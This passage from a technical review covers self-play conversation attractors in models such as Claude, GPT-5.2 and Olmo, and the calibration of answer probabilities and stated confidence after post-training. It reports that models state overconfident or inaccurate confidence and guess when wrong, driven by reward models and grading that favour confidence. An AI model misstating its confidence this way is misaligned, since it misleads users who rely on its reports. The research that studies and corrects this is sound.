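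The 2026 category covers long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which is narrower than the themes of cosmic unity in the first report. The 32% for Opus 4.1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that bliss was already becoming less common.

### Self-play in other models

In February 2026, researchers tried self-play with a wider range of models, using five open-ended prompts and 30-turn conversations. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and keep refining them. Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into word salad, and Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the conversation began normally but ended with both copies repeating the same two remarks about how gyms grade their routes.

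The researchers also tried to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual ending by using a system prompt to ban it from designing frameworks, writing code or producing decision trees. The ban alone failed in the one conversation described, which began casually but contained a branching decision system by turn 22. Combining the ban with a concrete topic, climbing, seems to have worked, since all three runs stayed on climbing, though in very technical terms.

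They also tested checkpoints of the open Olmo models:

- Early in SFT, the copies repeated lists of what an assistant can do, with ever longer chains of postscripts.
- At step 6,000 of SFT, all five conversations fell into word-for-word loops. In one loop, an assistant's disclaimer about having no personal desires alternated with thanks for understanding.
- After DPO, conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy fiction, with no clear attractor.
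- Early in reinforcement learning the content was rich and varied, but by step 2,300 four of five conversations had become meditative exchanges of a few words.
- The final models had no single characteristic ending, although several conversations got stuck in long farewells.

These observations come from more than one line of checkpoints, so they don't show how a single model changed over time. The samples are also tiny. Four meditative conversations out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

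The DPO result contrasts with Karouzos and colleagues' measurements on Olmo 3, in which DPO reduced the variety of single responses. A model can give more uniform answers to one prompt and still be less likely to get stuck in a 30-turn conversation.

### When different models debate

Ko and Geiping studied what happens when models whose conversations end in different ways are paired with each other. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which one side supported a proposal and the other opposed it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only copies of itself, for ten turns.

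They embedded each response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the remaining differences would mostly be due to the models. They then compared the last responses, called endpoints. W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their center, μ_A. The basin separation score is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, B, divided by W(A).

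The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own separate region. But the average squared distance between two sets of points always equals W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖², so

score = 1 + [W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²] / W(A)

The score can't fall below 1. If two models had the same distribution of endpoints, each would score 2 against the other. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

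Other results show modest differences between models. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Grouping endpoints by model gave a score of only 0.066 in a two-dimensional projection, so the groups overlapped a lot, but fewer than one in 1,000 random relabelings should score as high. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions. Models also separated when both sides were neutral discussants, so the debate roles aren't the only cause.

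If a model has one attractor for all topics, its conversations on different topics should grow more alike over time. In the full embedding space, the spread between topics shrank by 13% to 40% for three models and grew by 31% to 159% for the other five. The conversations of those five weren't converging on a single point, though the models may still have a recognizable style.

Ko and Geiping measure how much model B influences model A by drawing a line from A's self-play endpoint on a topic to B's. The pull, α, is how far along this line A ends up after debating B. It is 0 if A ends level with its own endpoint and 1 if it ends level with B's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. On average, the endpoints of two models were 24% closer together after they debated each other than after self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended up 68% closer,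 while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly farther apart.

The 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini, so it says little about how that model responds to others.

Random variation can also look like pull. If one of A's self-play debates happens to end unusually far from B, another debate would probably end closer to A's average, and the difference would be measured in α as movement toward B even if B had no influence. If each endpoint varies around its model's average with variance σ², and the averages are a distance d apart, the measured pull without any influence would be roughly σ²/(d² + 2σ²), or 0.33 when d equals σ. Scoring repeated self-play debates as if they were debates with another model would show how much of the measured pull is real.

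Some of the influence between models is clearly real, because it also shows up in what they wrote. A separate model rated each message for traits such as flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for such commentary, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Other models' commentary scores rose when they debated Haiku. Anthropic likewise found that half of Haiku 4.5's self-play conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

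### What clusters can't show

Even well-separated clusters of endpoints wouldn't prove that a model has attractors, because very different processes can produce the same clusters. Suppose 67% of conversations end in a mystical cluster. Any of these processes could be responsible:

| Process | Average stay in the cluster | Average time to return after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations enter with probability 0.10 per turn and leave with probability 0.05 | 20 turns | 10 turns |
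| Every turn is a fresh draw, with a 67% chance of mysticism | 3 turns | 1.5 turns |
| The opening message settles the matter | Permanent | Never |

In the fresh-draw case, mysticism is just a probable response. In the last case, the conversations never moved toward the cluster. Only the first case has the gradual approach and long stay that people usually mean by an attractor in conversations, and identifying it requires more than the final messages.

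Clusters can also come from the way researchers question a model. In another experiment from February 2026, researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset and, after each one, asked it to describe what it was feeling. Its answers formed about five clusters, one of them sensual, probably because about 20% of the conversations bordered on pornography. A simple classifier could often predict the cluster from the conversation alone, so the clusters may reflect what people had been talking about and how the question was worded. The experiment also didn't follow any conversation over time.

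A better test would be to pause self-play conversations at turn 15, replace a few messages in some of them with messages on another topic, and continue all of them to turn 50. If the edited conversations drifted back to the model's usual ending, that would be good evidence of an attractor. Varying the size of the edits would show how wide its basin is.

### Small biases that build up

According to one explanation, which Ko and Geiping trace to a 2025 essay by Scott Alexander, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. Suppose each message keeps a fraction g of the previous message's warmth and adds a small amount b of its own:

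next warmth = g × current warmth + b

Warmth approaches b/(1 − g) from any starting level. If b is 0.1, that limit is 0.2 when g is 0.5 and 1.0 when g is 0.9. A weak bias can therefore have a large effect if each reply closely matches the one before. With g = 0.9, a conversation that starts at zero covers 52% of the distance to the limit in seven turns and 96% in 30.

This fits the gradual stages of the bliss conversations and the absence of bliss in conversations that ended after about seven turns. The formula also predicts recovery from edits, since each turn removes a tenth of any disturbance.

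*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) examines chatbot conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The share of undesirable content so far strongly predicted whether the next message would be undesirable (odds ratio 4.7), while the length of the conversation made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the model's earlier output made later undesirable output more likely, but a user who kept steering toward harmful topics would produce the same correlation.

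Some tendencies don't build up over a conversation. When Ko and Geiping's models debated as neutral discussants, their opinions settled at different levels without becoming steadily more extreme. The explanation must account for why gratitude would escalate in one model when political opinions did not in others.

### A return to base-model behavior

Self-play is unlike most post-training conversations, where one side is a person with a request. Perhaps the model's assistant training stops working in such an unfamiliar setting, and the model reverts to the repetition common in base models. The word-for-word loops fit this explanation best.

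The Olmo checkpoints fit less well with the idea that the loops are left over from the base model. If they were, we might expect them to fade as SFT progresses, but they were worst at step 6,000, well after the start, and they consisted of an assistant's stock phrases. A reader of the experiment measured repetition by how much the transcripts could be compressed. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the compression ratio rose from 22 at step 1,000 of SFT to 46 at step 43,000. That trend is unreliable, though, because four measurements of a larger Olmo model, all labeled as the same SFT checkpoint, ranged from 17 to 54.

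The theory also doesn't easily explain the behavior of Mythos Preview, which remained coherent as it tried and failed to end its conversations. Loops of identical text may have a different cause from fluent but circular conversation. Running the same self-play with base models would be one way to test this.

### A trained character

Post-training gives a model a characteristic manner, and self-play may reveal it because no user is setting the direction. This is the most natural explanation for why conversations end so differently from model to model and why bliss disappeared between generations of Claude. It also fits Haiku's comments on the conversation, which two research groups observed in different settings.

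But these comparisons don't isolate the character training. New model generations can also differ in pretraining data and size, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the differences are personalities or just trained habits of style. Ko and Geiping also review contrary evidence from earlier research, which found that models move away from their assigned character during long conversations. One system drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

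Researchers could test the explanation directly by tuning copies of one base model on examples of different characters and comparing how their self-play conversations end. If character matters, a model tuned to be a brisk engineer should end its conversations differently from one tuned to be a warm philosopher.

### Confined internal states

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) proposes that collapse happens when a model's successive internal states become confined to a low-dimensional region during generation. The model then has few ways to continue, even if a sampler changes some of its words.

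Low-dimensional states could be a consequence of repetition as well as a cause, since repeated text produces similar activations. To test whether they are a cause, the paper's method finds the directions that reinforce themselves most in the values a model stores for earlier tokens, and weakens them during generation. Ordinary sampling typically collapsed when the entropy fell to about 2.0 nats per step. With the intervention, several models still produced good text at entropies as low as 0.8 nats.

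This is good evidence that self-reinforcing internal directions help cause collapse in long texts, but it doesn't establish where the directions come from. Small biases, leftover repetition or a trained character could all act through them, so the geometric account is compatible with any of the other explanations.

Johnson and Huo describe basins inside models differently. They average a model's internal states for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get a vector B, and for six undesirable phrases to get D. If C is the average state of the conversation so far, the sign of C · (D − B) indicates which kind of text the model will favor next. A formula based on these vectors predicted whether undesirable text would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, across seven models and three loaded questions.

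GPT-2, one of the models tested, had no post-training but also shifted from desirable to undesirable text at a temperature near zero, so such shifts require neither post-training nor random sampling. But the method measures only which of two chosen alternatives a model leans toward, so it can't discover an ending that nobody thought to include, such as two copies of Claude exchanging empty messages.

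## Calibration of answer probabilities before and after post-training

Users can judge how far to trust a model's answer by the probability the model assigns to it, but only if the model is calibrated. Base models are usually calibrated when they answer directly, and post-training usually makes them overconfident.

### Measuring calibration

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is normally the probability it assigns to its most likely option. To check calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with US medical licensing questions. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its confidence averaged 96%, while the older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

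A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For example, a model might answer 100 questions like this:

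| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Some studies compute expected calibration error (ECE) over only the option the model chose, and others over all the options, which gives smaller numbers. Suppose a model is always certain and gets 70% of four-option questions right. Over its chosen options, the ECE is 0.30. The other three options each have a probability of 0 but are right 10% of the time on average, so the ECE over all options is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured one model both ways and got 0.195 over the chosen options and 0.095 over all options.

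Calibration is different from accuracy and from ranking, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for ranking no better than chance.

| Confidence on 100 four-option questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
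|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on all, guessing at random | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the rest (16 right) | 70% | 0 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60, 90% on the rest | 70% | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Random guessing can be perfectly calibrated. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer is also calibrated if 70% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to double-check. If a calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to some answers and 40% to others, raising those values to 99% and 90% ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking as good as before.

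### Why prediction rewards calibration

Pretraining minimizes the average of −log π over the text. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope is zero when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.85 at p = 0.93 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, because an overconfident model has a large loss each time the word is "no".

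This explains calibration for single tokens, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. Most answers are longer than one token, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. The model's confidence that the capital of France is Paris is therefore the total probability of "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and every other string that gives that answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain when base models should be calibrated over such answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it can't lower its loss by adjusting the probability of its most likely answer based only on its confidence in that answer. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, for instance, could lower its loss by giving its top answer less probability in those cases. They assume that pretraining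 finds such improvements if they are easy to learn.

The model generates one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token to make "Paris" answers less likely. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

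Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered with a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

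Base models became underconfident when they reasoned in writing about mathematics problems. On a grade-school problem, 30 of 50 attempts might reach the right answer while the other 20 are spread over different wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is then 60%, but if most problems follow this pattern, that answer is right almost every time. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer beforehand. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict each model's answer distribution from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

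The theory predicts calibration after SFT, which has the same loss as pretraining, but only on questions like those in the training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version trained with DPO after SFT, but this is only one family of models.

### How sharpening causes overconfidence

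Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a large set of yes-or-no questions. Cubing 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.343 and 0.027, which become 0.927 and 0.073 when rescaled to sum to 1. The preferred answer doesn't change, so it is still right 70% of the time, but the model's confidence is now 93%. Its ECE on these questions has risen from 0 to 0.23.

Cubing is equivalent to a temperature of 1/3. Typicality bias would have the same effect if α were twice β.

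Rewarding correctness leads to overconfidence even without a bias. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability p and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The share of sampled answers that are correct always rises with p, the probability of giving the preferred answer, so the best strategy is to give that answer every time. Raising p from 0.7 to 1 increases the share from 58% to 70%, which helps anyone who samples one answer. But at p = 1, the model is 100% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time.

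A KL penalty limits the effect. In the exponential tilt, the log-odds of the preferred answer rise by 0.4/β, so confidence is 78% at β = 1, 93% at β = 0.24 and 99% at β = 0.1. This assumes that the model can't distinguish which of these questions it gets wrong from those it gets right. If training also makes more of its answers correct, accuracy rises with confidence and the gap between them is smaller.

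### From GPT-4 to later models

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence, a pair of reliability diagrams showing GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Both were measured on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and said that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". On the multiple-choice exams in the same report, the two versions were equally accurate on average, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

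Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a much larger effect in seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, ECE rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base models to between 0.33 and 0.66 in the post-trained ones, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

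Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which preference training exaggerates a majority's preference. They argue that the tendency to strongly favor one option carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

This is plausible and fits the calculations for the exponential tilt, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments show that four preference-trained models were overconfident, with ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20, and that further training could fix this. They don't vary the amount of preference collapse to see whether calibration changes with it. Xiao and colleagues also chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out the official post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. Their figures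 therefore shouldn't be read as typical of post-trained models.

### Training or chat format?

Post-trained models normally receive their prompts in a chat format that labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, while base models receive plain text. A comparison between the two can therefore mix up the effects of training and format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated them by testing post-trained models both ways. The averages for six models on MMLU were:

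| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Training accounts for 0.131 of the increase in ECE, and the chat format for 0.027. The study says its ECE covers all four options, but the numbers look more like ECEs for the chosen option alone. Gemma 3 4B, for example, had an ECE of 0.42 and an accuracy of 58%. A model with that accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.42 on its chosen options, but 0.21 over all four.

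The chat format matters more when someone asks the model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's. They asked whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". This probability was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The gap was 18 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 points when they stated it in words.

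The researchers call this "ownership bias". If the models were mainly trying to agree with the user, we would expect the opposite. The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.2, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. It also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options.

The name may be too strong, however. The researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the test measures how a model treats text labeled as its own. One version also asked about "your answer" while the other asked about "the answer", and this difference in wording could account for part of the gap.

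The finding suggests improving calibration by moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 for the probability of "true" and by 0.26 for confidence stated in words. It needs no training, labeled questions or access to the weights. But it only partly solves the problem. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences in all four should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's turn.

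### Before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can be useful at several points. Low confidence before it starts could flag a hard problem, a drop during reasoning could signal that an attempt should be abandoned, and confidence afterward could help choose among finished attempts. Li, Du and colleagues tested how three kinds of training affect each use in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026).

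They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the reinforcement-learning version was rewarded for correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the larger model's.

The confidence score is the average of −log p over the most likely candidates for the next token. It is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because −log p is then large for the others.

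| | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: AUROC for predicting which problems the model solves | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| During: points gained by stopping doubtful attempts | n/a | 8.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| After: accuracy of a vote among all attempts | 46.2% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| After: accuracy of a vote among the most confident 10% | 46.4% | 54.4% | 62.8% | 53.5% |

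The first row and the last two are averages over four benchmarks. The second row is the average over two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, when stopping cut the number of tokens to 30%.

Distillation gave the most useful confidence before the reasoning, and SFT during it. After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence was misleading, but its final confidence was the best guide to which attempts were right. The distilled model's confidence was informative early on, but late in the reasoning it became higher for wrong attempts than for right ones.

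Measuring confidence over only the informative part of each attempt improved some of these results. For the reinforcement-learning version, using the last 40% of the tokens raised the vote's accuracy to 63.5%. Li and colleagues chose that range by examining AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, but the largest improvement was on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 44.0%. The improvement therefore isn't limited to the problems used to choose the range.

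These results concern ranking, although the study calls them calibration. The confidence score isn't a probability, so it has no ECE. Ranking is also easier to repair. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the reinforcement-learning version was usually more confident about problems it failed than about those it solved. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.68, higher than the distilled model's, but it would take some labeled problems to know that the scores should be reversed.

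The study covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model, and each year's AIME has just 30 problems. Good early ranking also doesn't mean that a distilled model's stated confidence is well calibrated. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that on-policy distillation typically passes on the larger model's tendency to state confidence near 1.0.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest fix for overconfident answer probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides the logits of the options by a number τ before turning them into probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, τ = 3 undoes the cubing and brings confidence back from 93% to 70%. Developers choose the τ that minimizes the average of −log p over a set of labeled questions, where p is the probability of the correct option.

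Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. A single temperature τ also can't correct different calibration errors at once. If training had cubed a model's probabilities on chemistry questions and left those on history questions unchanged, a τ of 3 would correct the chemistry probabilities but make the model underconfident on history.

Labeled questions can be expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by choosing the temperature τ that best matches the post-trained model's probabilities to those of a base model. It uses only the questions on which both models choose the same answer, because including the others makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose the post-trained model picks A on a yes-or-no question and the base model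 gives A a probability of only 0.2. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for A below 0.5, so the closest match has an infinite τ. A few such questions can make the chosen τ far too large.

On MMLU, the method lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.098. The base model can be unrelated to the post-trained model. With Gemma-3-12B, the method lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. It needs unlabeled questions, a calibrated base model and access to the post-trained model's answer probabilities.

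### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues instead train the model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The loss is −log π for the correct letter, the same kind of loss that rewards calibration in pretraining. They compare the results with temperature scaling on similar questions and on a different benchmark, ARC-Challenge. The table gives ECE for chosen options.

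| Model | Similar questions: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

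Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did on similar questions, but on ARC-Challenge temperature scaling was slightly better for two of them. Fine-tuning also made every model a little more accurate. It didn't seem to undo the preference training, since an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to the originals' between 46% and 62% of the time. Unlike temperature scaling, fine-tuning requires access to the weights and enough computing power to train them.

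A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler version. Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE by arguing that perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. This is true by definition, because they define that threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated version of the model can reach. They don't say how to find the threshold for a real model.

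### Mixing the weights

Hu and colleagues mix the weights from before and after post-training, as Jang and colleagues did in their sampling tests. The post-trained weights get a share λ and the base weights get the rest. For the main results, they mix along an arc between the two sets of weights, but mixing along a straight line gave similar results. The table covers Gemma 3 12B. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer behavior around toxic text.

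| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even mix halves the expected calibration error (ECE) and is more accurate than either original model, but it follows instructions much less well. At λ = 0.9, nearly all the instruction following remains, but ECE is still 0.43. The trade-off was better for Llama 3.1 8B, where λ = 0.9 cut ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks with no loss of accuracy.

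Mixing requires both sets of weights, so users of closed models can't do it. But it requires no training or labeled questions, and it can restore some variety in open-ended writing, which temperature scaling of answer options can't do.

Mixing base weights into a post-trained model severely reduces its safety. Replacing a tenth of Gemma's post-trained weights with base weights lost about two-thirds of the improvement on ToxiGen. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't fully support this, since the Qwen2.5 7B mixtures scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. A developer choosing what to release would also compare the mixture with the post-trained model it replaces, not with the base model.

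## Stated confidence, guessing and abstention

Users who can't see a model's answer probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. The number or phrase it writes in reply is its verbalized confidence. Users can also tell the model to answer only if it is sure enough, and see whether it answers or declines.

These signals need not agree with the answer probability or with each other. A model writes "90%", like any other text, because training made it likely at that point. Suppose three models face questions on which their best answer is right 70% of the time, and users want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right.

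| Model | Probability of its answer | Confidence it states | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99% | Answers |
| B | 99% | 70% | Answers |
| C | 99% | 99% | Declines |

Only A's answer probability is accurate, only B's stated confidence is honest, and only C does what the users want.

Real models show similar mismatches. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR on questions that require combining several facts. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answer ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its stated confidence did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Both measures were badly overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.36 and 0.37. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were wrong that the stated confidence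 didn't reflect. The paper also cites an earlier study of RLHF models in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. Two SFT models gave a fairly wide range of ratings. Their preference-trained versions, one trained with DPO and the other with PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

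To find out why, the researchers took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better and added a stated confidence score to each response. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently gave the same response a higher reward when its confidence score was high than when it was low. This may be reasonable for good responses, but it also happened with the worse response in each pair. When the worse response had the high score and the better one the low score, reward models rated the worse response above the better one much more often than they did without the scores.

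Even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect through the exponential tilt. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 0.2 higher when it ends with "Confidence: 10" than with "Confidence: 7". At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of writing 10 by e², or 7.4. If the reference model wrote the two equally often, the target writes 10 in 88% of cases, whether or not the answer is right.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. For a preferred response c and a rejected response d, each with a high or low confidence score, it minimizes

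−log σ( r(c, high) − r(c, low) ) − log σ( r(d, low) − r(d, high) )

so the reward model learns to favor confidence in good responses and doubt in bad ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward r of what remains and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives

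r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

A response that scores 0.5 above average gains 0.4 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.4 if it states 10%. For a response 0.5 below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, when the model answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
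|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

The third row is the most direct evidence that the reward model's bias matters. The run in that row used the ordinary reward model but included prompts that asked for confidence, so training could reinforce high stated confidence. The resulting model seems to have claimed nearly full confidence almost every time.

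Ordinary PPO is less clearly harmful. Leng and colleagues write that it worsens calibration compared with SFT, but it lowered ECE on four of six datasets when the Llama model answered directly. For Mistral 7B, it raised ECE on five of the six, by less than 0.02 each time.

The two remedies cut ECE on CommonsenseQA without improving AUROC, so they mainly lowered the model's confidence overall and didn't make it a better guide to which answers were right. They also left large calibration errors on other tasks. On grade-school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.80. On two tests of general helpfulness, both methods scored about as well as ordinary PPO.

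### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers argue that models keep guessing partly because the usual way of grading them rewards guessing.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and declining to answer scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

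Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. One model declines all 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

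| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They would rather change these benchmarks than add more tests for false answers, because developers care most about scores on the main ones. Each question would state a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model could adjust when it answers. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, which doesn't require it to write down a probability.

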